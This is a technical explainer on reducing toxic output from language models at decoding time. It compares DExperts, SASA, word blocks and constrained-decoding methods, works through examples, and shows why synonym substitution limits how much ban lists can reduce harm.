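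GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 52.0% of 10,000 harmless prompts. DExperts lowered this to 12.8%, while perplexity rose from 25.5 to 32.4. Without the expert, a model of acceptable text, the toxicity rate was 19.1% and perplexity was 52.0, so the expert improved both. About 650 comments of toxic data were enough for DExperts to match the best earlier method in the comparison. It also worked on a small GPT-3 model through OpenAI's API, which at the time returned the 100 most likely tokens.

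### Penalising only the tokens that differ most

DExperts changes the logit of every token that survives truncation. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such broad suppression damages useful text, and proposes soft contrastive decoding instead. Like DExperts, this method uses a small model trained on toxic text, but it penalises only the tokens on which that model and the main one disagree most.

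At each step, the method measures the divergence δ between the two models' predictions and converts it into a strength between 0 and 1:

α = ln(1 + δ) ÷ (1 + ln(1 + δ))

This one number controls both the size of the penalty and the share of the vocabulary that receives it, within upper and lower limits. The decoder ranks the tokens that the toxic model favors by how strongly it favors them, then subtracts α times the absolute value of the toxic model's logit from the logit of each top-ranked token. The logits change little when the two models nearly agree.

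The most divergent tokens can still be numerous. If δ is 0.1, α is 0.087, which selects about 13,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 before the limits apply. The size of the penalty is also somewhat arbitrary, because adding 10 to all the toxic model's logits would change the penalty without changing the model's predictions. The closest-distribution result therefore doesn't cover this method.

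Shao and colleagues used soft contrastive decoding to rewrite toxic training data, not to filter replies to users. They fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the rewritten text and measured how often it produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. The original model did so for 54% of prompts, compared with 48% after fine-tuning on text rewritten with instructions alone and 26% when soft contrastive decoding was added to the rewriting. For a kind of toxicity missing from the rewriting data, the three figures were 40%, 38% and 29%.

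The method worked well with a 3-billion-parameter rewriting model but had almost no effect with a 7-billion-parameter one. The full procedure, which also generates several rewrites and picks the best, reached 18%. The fine-tuned model's output became much less varied, as the share of distinct three-word sequences fell from 0.46 to 0.22.

### SASA

*Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SASA (self-disciplined autoregressive sampling), which estimates the risk from the main model's own activations and so needs no second model.

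Beforehand, they ran about 2 million human-labelled comments through the model and recorded the activations at the last token of each. They fitted one bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the activations from toxic comments and another, with the same spread, to those from non-toxic comments. Because the spread is the same, the best boundary between the two is flat and can be calculated with a simple formula, without a training loop.

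While the model is writing, SASA does the following at each step:

1. It takes the candidate tokens that survive top-p truncation.
2. It appends each candidate to the text so far and computes the resulting activations.
3. It measures the margin, which is the distance from the boundary. The margin is positive on the non-toxic side and negative on the toxic side.
4. It passes the margins through softmax, which turns them into scores m that sum to 1.
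5. It adds β × m to each candidate's logit and samples.

SASA therefore rewards the safer candidates instead of penalising tokens on a list. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so this is equivalent to penalising the other candidates by at most β.

The rule comes from an explicit objective: choose the distribution q that maximises

(average of m under q) − (1 ÷ β) × KL(q‖p)

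The smaller β is, the more the objective penalizes q for departing from the original distribution p. Ko and colleagues prove that step 5 gives the best possible q. The argument for the hard block also works here. Let r be the distribution that SASA samples from, which is p × e^(βm) rescaled to sum to 1. The objective then equals a constant minus KL(q‖r) ÷ β, so it is largest when q = r. SASA is therefore optimal for its own scores at a single step, but this doesn't show that the scores track harm or that a series of optimal steps produces the best text.

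In one example from the paper, the candidates after a toxic prompt were "and" (58%), "which" (31%), "even" (4%), "as" (4%) and "so" (3%). SASA raised "even" to 99% and lowered "which" to 1%, and the rest rounded to zero. No list of banned words would contain any of these. The change is about 3.1 nats, three times the change from blocking "pot", so a soft method can alter the next-token probabilities more than a hard block does.

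Ko and colleagues ran their main test on Llama-2-7B with the difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. For each prompt, they generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, scored each one's toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, and took the highest score. They then repeated the test with a hard block on 403 words. They measured perplexity with Llama-2-70B.

| β | Toxicity, SASA alone | Perplexity | Toxicity with word block | Perplexity |
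|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.829 | 5.7 | 0.517 | 14.2 |
| 50 | 0.624 | 6.8 | 0.318 | 18.0 |
| 100 | 0.528 | 7.0 | 0.247 | 18.8 |
| 300 | 0.442 | 7.2 | 0.190 | 19.5 |
| 500 | 0.426 | 7.2 | 0.178 | 19.7 |

Without any intervention, toxicity was 0.87 and perplexity was 5.3. The effect of SASA alone had nearly levelled off by β = 300, probably because the safest candidate already had almost all the probability at most steps.

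At β = 500, the word block lowered average maximum toxicity from 0.426 to 0.178 and raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7, or roughly one extra nat per token. SASA alone never came close to 0.178. But SASA alone was the more efficient way to reach moderate toxicity. At β = 100, it almost matched the 0.517 that the block reached with β = 10, at half the perplexity.

The drop to 0.178 may also exaggerate the reduction in harm. Liu and colleagues warned that automatic toxicity classifiers rely partly on superficial features. A classifier that reacts strongly to swear words will give a lower score once those words are gone, even if the text is still insulting. Some of the rise in perplexity may come from polite, readable continuations of obscene sentences. Ko and colleagues didn't report human ratings that could settle either point.

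In other tests, SASA reduced toxicity from 0.727 to 0.234 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. On GPT-2 Large, it reached a toxicity of 0.267 at a perplexity of 15.4, compared with 0.380 at 14.3 for self-debiasing. Generation with Llama-2 took 3.1 hours instead of 2.9.

### Later tests of SASA

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, reran SASA while testing their own rival method. They used the original SASA code but set the temperature to 0.1 and generated three continuations per prompt. They also tested RAD (reward-augmented decoding), a 2023 method that adjusts logits as SASA does but gets its scores from a separate reward model. The table shows average maximum toxicity on the difficult prompts, with perplexity in brackets.

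| Model | No intervention | SASA, β = 500 | RAD, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.591 (4.1) | 0.557 (4.2) | 0.134 (7.2) |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.572 (3.5) | 0.546 (6.4) | 0.167 (6.1) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.341 (4.3) | 0.281 (5.7) | 0.129 (7.1) |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.547 (3.4) | 0.283 (11.8) | 0.149 (6.0) |

SASA had little effect on three of the four models. On Gemma it roughly halved toxicity but more than tripled perplexity. Saglam and Kalogerias blame the low temperature, which concentrates the probability on one token so that SASA's adjustments can't move it. That fits the arithmetic of gaps, but it can't be the whole explanation, because RAD worked well at the same temperature. SASA's softmax may be part of the problem. It makes the candidates' scores sum to 1, so ten candidates with similar margins each get about 0.1 and their order hardly changes, however toxic they all are.

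At a temperature of 1 with 25 continuations, Saglam and Kalogerias closely reproduced the original result for GPT-2 Large. With β = 100, they measured a toxicity of 0.448 and a perplexity of 13.6, almost the same as the 0.433 and 13.6 in the SASA paper. On Qwen3-4B, however, SASA only reduced toxicity from 0.589 to 0.558. The retest didn't include the word block, so it doesn't show whether the fall from 0.426 to 0.178 would also occur in newer models.

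## Where the suppressed probability goes

A penalty or a block lowers the probability of the listed tokens by an amount the operator can calculate in advance. The lost probability goes to the other tokens, some of which may be unlisted equivalents of the listed ones. A short calculation gives the share that these equivalents receive at a single step.

### One step with three groups of tokens

Suppose that at some point in a reply, every possible next token belongs to one of three groups: listed harmful tokens, with a total probability of L = 0.50; unlisted tokens that do the same harm, with S = 0.30; and harmless tokens, with H = 0.20. The chance of harm at this step is L + S = 0.80.

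| | Unchanged | Soft penalty, λ = 2 | Hard block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed tokens | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Unlisted equivalents | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Harmless tokens | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Total harm | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| KL divergence from the original (nats) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

The penalty removes about three quarters of the listed words and the block removes all of them, but harm falls by only a fifth with the penalty and a quarter with the block. Searching the output for listed words therefore makes both methods look more effective at reducing harm than they are.

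The block moves more probability to equivalents than the penalty does, but leaves less harm in total. Neither method changes the logit of an unlisted token, so the probabilities of equivalents and harmless text stay in a ratio of 3 to 2, and the probability that listed tokens lose is split in the same ratio. The penalty takes 38 points from the listed tokens, of which 23 go to equivalents and 15 to harmless text. The block takes all 50, of which 30 go to equivalents and 20 to harmless text.

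So a rise in synonyms after a block doesn't mean that the block has increased harm. At a single step, a block can increase harm only if some of the listed tokens are harmless there. If all of them were harmless at this step, as "pot" is in most recipes, harm would start at 0.30 and the block would double it to 0.60.

### The most a list can achieve

In general, a penalty gives the three groups weights of L × e^(−λ), S and H, which the decoder rescales to sum to 1. The first two groups are harmful, so

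harm = (L × e^(−λ) + S) ÷ (L × e^(−λ) + S + H)

As λ grows, harm falls towards a minimum of S ÷ (S + H), which a hard block reaches exactly. In the example, the minimum is 0.60 and a λ of 5 already brings harm down to 0.603, so a larger penalty would barely reduce it further.

Lengthening the list reduces harm much more. If the operator adds half of the equivalents, the floor drops to 0.43. Even a soft penalty of 2 on the longer list reduces harm to 0.54, which is less than remains with a hard block on the shorter list.

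In a second example, the list covers most of the harmful probability. L is still 0.50, but the equivalents have only 0.05 and harmless tokens have 0.45. Harm starts at 0.55 and falls to 0.21 with λ = 2 or 0.10 with a hard block. The KL divergences are still 0.33 and 0.69 nats, because they depend only on L and λ. Two operators who use hard blocks can therefore change their models by the same amount, yet one can be left with six times as much harm as the other.

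The rule is simpler in terms of odds. The odds of harm are L + S to H before a hard block and S to H after it. The block multiplies the odds by S ÷ (L + S), the share of the harmful probability that the list misses. In the first example, the list misses 37.5%, so the odds fall from 4 to 1 to 1.5 to 1. In the second, it misses 9%, so the odds fall from about 1.2 to 1 to 0.11 to 1.

The next table applies this rule to three starting levels of harm. Coverage is the share of harmful probability that falls on listed tokens. Each cell shows the harm left after a hard block.

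| Harm before the block | 50% coverage | 90% coverage | 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 66.7% | 28.6% | 3.8% |
| 99% | 98.0% | 90.8% | 49.7% |

In the bottom row, the model is almost certain to write something harmful, and a list that covers nine tenths of the harmful probability still leaves a 91% chance of harm. The harmless tokens have so little probability to scale up that the few synonyms the list misses outweigh them.

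Coverage also depends little on the length of the list. A list of a thousand insults covers almost none of the probability at a step where the model gives most of it to an insult that isn't listed. When Schick and colleagues blocked 403 words, profanity fell by a third but threats hardly decreased. The formula predicts this if most of the probability of a threat lies on ordinary words.

Methods that score every candidate token, such as DExperts and SASA, aren't bound by this floor because they can lower the logits of unlisted equivalents, which changes the ratio of S to H. How much harmful text they suppress depends on how accurately they score harm.

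### How greedy decoding can pick the synonym every time

With sampling, the block in the first example at least gives harmless text a 40% chance. Greedy decoding may give harmless text no chance, because it picks the single most probable token and ignores the total probability of any group of tokens.

Suppose the listed group is one word with a probability of 50%, the equivalents are one synonym with 30%, and four harmless words have 5% each. Without intervention, greedy decoding picks the listed word. With a block or any penalty above 0.51, it picks the synonym instead, so the chance of harm at this step is still 100%.

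Good coverage doesn't always prevent this. Suppose that in the second example the only equivalent is a synonym with 5% probability, and ten harmless words have 4.5% each. After a block, sampling would produce harmless text nine times in ten, but greedy decoding would choose the synonym every time. If one of the harmless words had 6%, greedy decoding would always choose that word instead.

Settings close to greedy decoding have a similar effect. With the four harmless words at 5% each, the synonym has a 90% chance after the block at a temperature of 0.5, compared with 60% at a temperature of 1. If the sampler then applies top-p at 0.5, only the synonym is left. An operator who chooses low-randomness settings for reliability should therefore check which token ranks second, because the model will write that one when the first is blocked.

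### The pot and the saucepan

The floor also depends on what the operator wants, as the soup example shows. On its current help page, OpenAI bans "pot" and notes that the response might include "saucepan" instead.

If the cook lacks only a pot, "saucepan" is harmless, so S is zero and the block eliminates the chance of unusable advice. "Saucepan" becomes an unlisted equivalent if the cook has no cookware at all, and the block then lowers that chance only from 88.1% to 66.5% with the invented logits used earlier.

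The decoder does the same thing for both cooks. The cooks would sort the words into groups differently, but the decoder has no access to their groupings. An operator can compute Z and the KL divergence from the logits alone, but has to decide what counts as an equivalent before computing the floor.

### Red buses and blue buses

Psychologists and economists studied the same arithmetic in human choices long before language models existed. They call it the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available.

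Germán Rodríguez recounts that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula now called softmax in machine learning from this requirement in 1959. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, shows that, conversely, softmax satisfies the requirement. The shared total cancels in the ratio of two softmax probabilities, leaving e raised to the difference between their scores, so the ratio doesn't depend on any third option.

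This property is convenient for statisticians because they can calculate the probabilities for any smaller set of options by rescaling those for the full set, as a decoder does after blocking a token. But it gives strange answers when two options are close substitutes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2000), in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden*, credits the economist Gerard Debreu with pointing this out first, in a 1960 review of Luce's book. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations".

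The usual illustration is a city where half the commuters drive, a quarter take a red bus and a quarter take a blue bus that differs only in its paint. If the city withdraws the red bus, those passengers would presumably switch to the blue one, and half the commuters would still drive. But the independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the ratio of drivers to blue-bus passengers to stay at two to one, so the model predicts that two thirds of commuters will drive.

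The red bus corresponds to a listed word, the blue bus to a synonym for it, and the car to harmless text. A person determined to insult someone will switch to the synonym if the listed word is unavailable, as a real passenger would take the other bus. Softmax instead divides the suppressed probability between the synonym and the harmless text in proportion to their original probabilities. The comparison below shows both patterns and the operator's preferred outcome for the example with L = 0.50, S = 0.30 and H = 0.20.

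| What happens to the blocked 0.50 | Equivalents | Harmless tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All of it goes to the closest substitutes | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Softmax shares it in proportion | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| All of it goes to harmless text | 0.30 | 0.70 |

At a single step, then, the flaw that troubled the economists helps the operator. If the model substituted words as people do, the probability of harm would stay at 0.80 and the block would change only the wording.

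The independence of irrelevant alternatives is an assumption about human choices that data can refute. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Hausman and McFadden published a test in 1984 that compares estimates from the full set of options with estimates from a subset. If the assumption holds, the two shouldn't differ systematically. This test is unnecessary for a decoder at a fixed prefix, because suppressing some tokens leaves the probability ratios among the others unchanged by construction.

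The guarantee covers only that step. Kim and Choi point out that a ban does not change the model's internal state at a given prefix, but it does change which token comes next and therefore all the text that follows. From the new prefix, the model may still produce the same harmful content over several tokens.

Economists dealt with close substitutes by using a nested logit model, which Ben-Akiva and McFadden introduced in the 1970s. In this model, people choose in stages. In the academy's example, a traveller works out the best way of getting to each destination and then uses that to pick a destination. Options in the same group can then be closer substitutes for one another than for options outside it.

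An operator could use the same idea to limit harm by setting the total probability of the harmful group and leaving the model's relative probabilities within each group unchanged. To bring harm from 0.80 to 0.05 in the example, the decoder would subtract 4.33 from the logit of every harmful token, listed or not. The operator would therefore need to identify the unlisted harmful tokens, and could then have added them to the list.

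### Why averages over many prompts mislead

The formula for harm holds separately at each prefix, so an operator can't apply it to averages. Betancourt makes the general point about choice models that the average of several sets of probabilities usually lacks the independence property, even if each set has it.

Suppose half of an assistant's prompts are hostile and half are ordinary. The next token is almost certain to be harmful after a hostile prompt and harmless after an ordinary one.

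| | L | S | H | Harm before block | Harm after block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile prompt | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.975 |
| Ordinary prompt | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Average | 0.305 | 0.20 | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.493 |

The block barely reduces average harm, from 0.505 to 0.493, whereas putting the averages of S and H into the formula predicts a fall to 0.29. Almost all the probability removed from the listed tokens comes from the hostile prompt, where there is hardly any harmless text to receive it. The average row makes it look as though the model picked synonyms on purpose, although each step followed the proportional rule exactly. An operator can avoid this mistake by calculating the floor for each prompt before averaging.

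### An early test on toxic prompts

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) compared a soft method with a hard one on GPT-2. The paper also introduced a collection of 100,000 sentence openings from English web pages, about 22,000 of which are themselves toxic. Tests of self-debiasing, DExperts and SASA later drew on this collection.

The soft method, vocabulary shifting, first learned how strongly each token is associated with toxic or non-toxic text. At every step it then raised the logits of the tokens associated with non-toxic text, which amounts to penalising the rest. The hard method, a word filter, set the probability of every word on a public list of profanity and slurs to zero.

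Gehman and colleagues measured toxicity as the SASA tests later did, by taking the highest Perspective API score among 25 continuations of each opening. The table gives the average of these maximums and the share of openings with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. For comparison, it includes a version of GPT-2 that Gehman and colleagues trained further on non-toxic text.

| Method | Highest score, toxic openings | At least one toxic | Highest score, non-toxic openings | At least one toxic |
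|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.75 | 88% | 0.51 | 48% |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.70 | 80% | 0.46 | 39% |
| Word filter | 0.68 | 81% | 0.48 | 43% |
| Further training | 0.57 | 59% | 0.37 | 23% |

Neither decoding method made much difference, and the hard filter didn't clearly beat soft vocabulary shifting. The filter had a slightly lower average score on toxic openings, but vocabulary shifting did better on both measures for non-toxic ones. These results don't isolate the effect of hard versus soft suppression, because vocabulary shifting can change the logit of any token, while the filter affects only the words on its list.

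The results show that toxic text without listed words was common. The filter gave listed words zero probability, so the remaining continuations scored as toxic because of other words, unless some listed words got through in an unusual spelling. The model wrote at least one such toxic continuation for 81% of the toxic openings.

Gehman and colleagues reported only the total for toxic continuations, so it is unclear how much of that text was substitution. Some of the 25 continuations may have been toxic without any listed word even before the filter was applied. To measure substitution, one would have to separate the toxic continuations with listed words from those without, then see how much the second group grows when the filter is on.

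Taking the worst of 25 tries also hides moderate improvements. If all toxic openings were equally likely to lead to toxic continuations and the tries were independent, a fall from 88% to 81% would mean that the toxic share of single continuations fell from 8.1% to 6.4%, or by about a fifth. This estimate is rough because openings vary a great deal, but it suggests that the filter did more than the fall from 88% to 81% implies.

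The scorer, Perspective, is another source of doubt. As in the SASA tests, its reliance on individual words may make a word filter look better than it is. Gehman and colleagues warn that it can also flag a harmless sentence such as "I'm a gay man", and its scores don't reflect the filter's success in leaving such sentences alone. When they rated 100 GPT-2 continuations themselves, their ratings correlated at only 0.65 with Perspective's scores, compared with 0.83 for web documents.

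### A newer test with a harmless target

The Taboo experiment by Candussio and colleagues comes closer to measuring substitution, and it uses much newer models. The forbidden words on a card correspond to the listed tokens, and the word that players must guess corresponds to the meaning an operator might want to suppress. If a guesser can still identify that word after the block, other words have conveyed the meaning.

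Two models each read a description and guessed the answer. Candussio and colleagues counted a success if the first token of the right answer was among the guessing model's ten most likely next tokens. The table compares descriptions written without restriction with those written while the decoder blocked every token that could begin a forbidden word.

| Model that wrote the description | Used a forbidden word verbatim | Guessed by Gemma 3 4B | Guessed by gpt-oss-20b |
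|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.1% → 0% | 24.7% → 17.5% | 9.3% → 7.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | 55.2% → 0% | 17.5% → 24.2% | 6.2% → 2.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | 45.9% → 0% | 21.6% → 19.6% | 6.7% → 5.7% |

The block removed words that the models would otherwise have used in about half of their descriptions. This made the answer somewhat harder to guess in five of the six comparisons, but far from impossible. The answer became easier to guess in the sixth, which may be partly because gpt-oss-20b without reasoning gave away the answer itself in 17.5% of blocked descriptions, up from 12.9%. Human guessers identified the answer from 38% of the descriptions written under generation-time blocking.

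Describing the answer without the listed words is the goal in Taboo, but it would be a failure for an operator who wanted to keep the subject out of the replies, and a search for listed words could never detect it. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because the prompt told the models to describe the answer, which encouraged other wordings. The guess rates were also low to begin with, and the largest drop in the table, from 24.7% to 17.5%, amounts to 14 of the 194 cards. Because the models wrote whole descriptions using greedy decoding, the figures combine the effects of many steps and can't confirm the one-step formula.

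When Candussio and colleagues used a prompt instruction instead of a block, the descriptions lost more of their meaning. Human guessers were right only 23% of the time, and Gemma's success rate with its own descriptions fell to 11.3%. A few forbidden words still appeared. The proportional rule doesn't apply to an instruction, because the instruction becomes part of the prefix and can change every logit, including those of unlisted synonyms.

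Telling a model to avoid a concept may not completely remove its meaning from the text either. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that such instructions eliminated the concept's listed names from the output, but the text was still closer in meaning to the concept than text from prompts that had never mentioned it. The difference in similarity score was small, at 0.012 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.021).

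## Constraining whole sequences without distorting them

The floor on harm in the previous section applies to a single step with a fixed prefix. A reply takes hundreds of steps, and a block that makes the smallest possible change at each one can still produce a text that the model would very rarely have written. This happens because a ban on a phrase takes effect only at the phrase's last token, when every remaining continuation may be odd.

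### A ban list as an automaton

Software for constrained decoding often represents a rule as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that can change state with each new token. A ban on "saucepan", which the tokenizer splits into "sauce" and "pan", uses three states: neutral, just after "sauce", and forbidden. A second "sauce" in a row leaves the automaton in the "sauce" state, because "pan" could still come next. No token leads out of the forbidden state, and a text obeys the ban if the automaton never enters it.

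The automaton needs at most one state per token on the list, plus a neutral state, so a list of a thousand five-token phrases needs at most about 5,000 states.

Some rules, unlike a ban list, need a grammar. In JSON, every opening bracket must have a closing one, at any depth, and a machine with a fixed number of states can't track unlimited nesting. The software therefore adds a stack to record which brackets are open. Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that two grammars describing the same texts always permit the same next tokens, although one can be far slower to run.

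Decoders usually enforce either kind of rule by local masking. At each step the decoder removes every token after which no permitted text is possible, rescales the probabilities of the rest and samples. A JSON rule restricts the text from the first character, while a ban list has no effect until a banned phrase is one token from completion, because until then some harmless continuation always exists.

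### How local masking distorts the text

Suppose a reply begins with token A with probability 0.9 or token B with probability 0.1. The model completes a banned phrase 99% of the time after A and never after B.

Neither token is on the list, so local masking doesn't change the first step, and the reply starts with A 90% of the time. The decoder then blocks the phrase, and the other continuations, which together had 1% of the probability, receive all of it. The true conditional distribution is instead the model's distribution over whole texts, with those that contain the phrase removed and the rest rescaled.

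| Text | Original model | Local masking | True conditional distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then the banned phrase | 0.891 | 0 | 0 |
| A, then something else | 0.009 | 0.900 | 0.083 |
| B | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.917 |

The model originally gave B eleven times the probability of the second text. Local masking makes the second text a hundred times as likely as it was and leaves B's probability unchanged.

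The hard block is the closest distribution to the original at each step, but not over whole texts. There, the closest distribution that avoids the phrase is the true conditional one, which is −ln(0.109) = 2.2 nats from the original. Local masking is 4.1 nats away.

Soft penalties have the same problem. A penalty of λ = 2 on the token that completes the phrase lowers the phrase's probability only from 0.89 to 0.84. Penalizing whole texts instead, by multiplying the probability of every text that contains the phrase by e^(−2) and then rescaling, lowers it to 0.53. The token penalty has less effect because it can move probability only to the rare alternatives after A, while the whole-text penalty can also move it to B.

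Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found a real case much like this one in *AdapTrack*. They asked a model to complete a call to PyTorch, a machine learning library, that would compute the rank of a matrix. The model gave 57% probability to `matrix_rank`, which newer versions of PyTorch no longer have, 19% to its replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2% to `matrix_power`, which computes something else. Local masking allowed the token "matrix", because a valid name begins that way, and then blocked "rank". This raised `matrix_power` to 58%, while `linalg.matrix_rank` got only 20%.

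### The correction

The decoder can avoid this by taking account of where each token is likely to lead. Let h be the chance that the finished text obeys the rule if the model carries on as usual from a given prefix. Then

corrected probability of a token = original probability × (h after the token ÷ h before it)

Mathematicians call this Doob's h-transform. It follows from Bayes' rule, and if the decoder applies it at every step, the finished texts have the true conditional distribution. In the example, h is 0.01 after A and 1 after B. Before either token is chosen, h is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109. The corrected probability of A is therefore 0.9 × 0.01 ÷ 0.109, or 8.3%.

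Alpay and Senturk prove that local masking gives the right probabilities at a step only if h is the same after every permitted token. Otherwise, the KL divergence of the masked distribution from the correct one is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest h to the smallest. In the example, this bound is ln(100) ≈ 4.6 nats, and the actual divergence is 1.9 nats.

A soft penalty on whole texts needs a similar correction. In place of h, the decoder uses an average weight, where texts with the phrase have weight e^(−λ) and texts without it have weight 1. After A, with λ = 2, that average is 0.144, which is equivalent to subtracting 1.94 from A's logit. This is the ideal penalty Cohen and colleagues derived, for a 99% chance of harm. The reply would then start with A 56% of the time.

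Nobody can calculate h exactly for a large language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible continuations of 20 tokens. Each method below either estimates h or avoids using it. The table shows how often each method would start the reply with A, assuming that the banned phrase ends one token after A. The correct rate is 8.3%.

| Method | Starts with A | When the result is exact |
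|---|---|---|
| Local masking | 90% | If h is equal after all permitted tokens |
| Rejection sampling | 8.3% | Always |
| Adaptive weighted rejection sampling, 5 parallel texts | about 60% | As the number of texts grows without limit |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo, 10 rewrites | 34% | As the number of rewrites grows without limit |
| AdapTrack | 8.3% | Among the texts it has explored |
| Approximately Aligned Decoding | 9.1% | No general guarantee |

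### Throwing away whole texts

Rejection sampling is the simplest remedy. The model writes a complete text without interference, and if the text contains a listed phrase, the software discards it and starts again. The accepted texts exactly follow the model's original distribution, conditioned on containing no listed phrase.

The average number of attempts is 1 ÷ h, with h measured at the start, which is about nine in the example. If a listed phrase appears in only 5% of replies, the average is 1.05, so rejection sampling adds very little computation for a well-behaved model and ordinary prompts. It also works through any API because it doesn't use the logits.

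The number of attempts needed rises steeply when violations are common. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) point out in *Approximately Aligned Decoding* that if every token has the same chance of breaking the rule, this number grows exponentially with the length of the text. If that chance is 1%, a 500-token text would need about 150 attempts. An operator therefore has to limit the number of attempts and decide what to return, such as a refusal, if they all fail.

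Rejection sampling can also apply a soft penalty to whole texts. The software keeps every text without the phrase and keeps each text containing it with probability e^(−λ), which is 13.5% for λ = 2. In the example, this takes 4.4 attempts on average and gives the phrase its correct probability of 0.53.

### Writing several texts in parallel

Adaptive weighted rejection sampling applies the same idea to single tokens. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*. At each step the decoder does the following:

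1. It draws a token from the model's distribution and checks it against the rule.
2. If the token breaks the rule, the decoder removes it, rescales the rest and draws again. The first permitted token becomes part of the text.
3. It goes on drawing in the same way until it gets a second permitted token, which may be the same one. This token serves only for the estimate in step 4.
4. It computes (1 − r) ÷ (n + 1), where r is the total probability of the tokens removed before the first success and n is the number removed in both rounds.

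The first two steps give the same distribution as local masking without checking the whole vocabulary. On a pattern-matching task, they took 0.13 seconds per text instead of 6.91. The saving matters less for a ban list than for slow checks, such as parsing unfinished code.

The number from step 4 is an unbiased estimate of how much of the original probability was on permitted tokens at that position. Suppose only two tokens can follow A, a banned one with probability 99% and a permitted one with probability 1%. If the decoder draws the banned token first, which happens 99% of the time, the estimate is 0.005. Otherwise it is 0.5 or, very rarely, 1. The average is exactly 0.01, the permitted token's probability.

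Sequential Monte Carlo writes several texts in parallel and uses these estimates to weight them, multiplying each text's weight by its estimate at every step. From time to time it redraws the set in proportion to the weights, which copies promising texts and drops poor ones. Suppose nine of ten texts start with A and weigh about 0.01 each, while the tenth starts with B and weighs 1. The redraw then favours B by the correct ratio, 92% to 8%.

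This works only if at least one text starts with B. With five texts, there is a 59% chance that all of them start with A, in which case no weighting can produce a text that starts with B.

Lipkin and colleagues tested their method on five kinds of text with versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The share of valid JSON documents rose from 78% with local masking to 90%, while the time per document rose from 3.8 to 10.5 seconds. When the task was to express an agent's goal in a planning language, accuracy rose from 18% to 53%. It didn't improve for molecule design or pattern matching. Generating ten JSON documents without constraints and discarding the invalid ones reached 85% in 6.2 seconds.

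### Rewriting a finished text

Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from a permitted text and changes it bit by bit. Local masking provides the first text. The software then cuts the text at some point, writes a new ending with local masking, and accepts the new version with probability

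min(1, (P(new) × q(old)) ÷ (P(old) × q(new)))

Here P is the original model's probability of a text, and q is the probability of producing that text from the other version by cutting and rewriting. The formula uses only the ratio of the two P values, so the total probability of all permitted texts, which nobody can compute, cancels out.

In the simplest variant, the software always rewrites from the beginning. If the current text starts with A, it proposes a B text one time in ten and always accepts it. If the current text starts with B, it usually proposes an A text but accepts only one in a hundred. The share of texts starting with A falls from 90% to 34% after ten rewrites and to 9% after forty. Rejection sampling would be a better choice than the chain here, because it is exact and would need only nine texts on average.

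Its advantage is that the operator can stop at any time and still have a permitted text. This matters when rejection sampling would rarely produce one. When Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for database test files in a strict format, only 2 of 500 unconstrained samples were valid. On a set of smaller problems, ten rewrites from the beginning reduced the measured KL divergence about fivefold compared with local masking, while rewriting from random positions halved it.

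The test files also covered more of the database software's code, 33.7% of branches compared with 28.3% for local masking. Oddly, the variant furthest from the true distribution had the best coverage. Closely matching the model's distribution therefore doesn't guarantee the most useful texts, even in an application that depends on variety.

### Going back a few tokens

A person who has typed "matrix_" and remembers that `matrix_rank` no longer exists will delete the word and start it again. AdapTrack can also go back and redo earlier choices. For each prefix it has visited, it keeps an estimate of h, which starts at 1. At each new step it checks every possible next token, lowers the estimates back to the beginning of the sequence, and recalculates the probability of each earlier choice. It keeps each choice with a probability equal to the choice's new probability divided by its old one.

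After AdapTrack writes A, 99% of the probability for the next step is on forbidden tokens, so its estimate of h falls to 0.01 and the probability of A falls from 0.9 to 0.083. It then keeps A with a probability of 9.2% and otherwise goes back and writes B. In the PyTorch case, the probability of "matrix" fell from 60.46% to 0.55%.

Li and colleagues tested four models on 419 TensorFlow functions whose names had changed between versions. With greedy decoding, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B gave the correct current name 11% of the time with local masking and 51% with AdapTrack. AdapTrack called the model about 60% more often in this test. On general programming problems the gains were at most 8%. Their proof guarantees the right ratios only among texts that AdapTrack explored, because AdapTrack treats h as 1 everywhere else.

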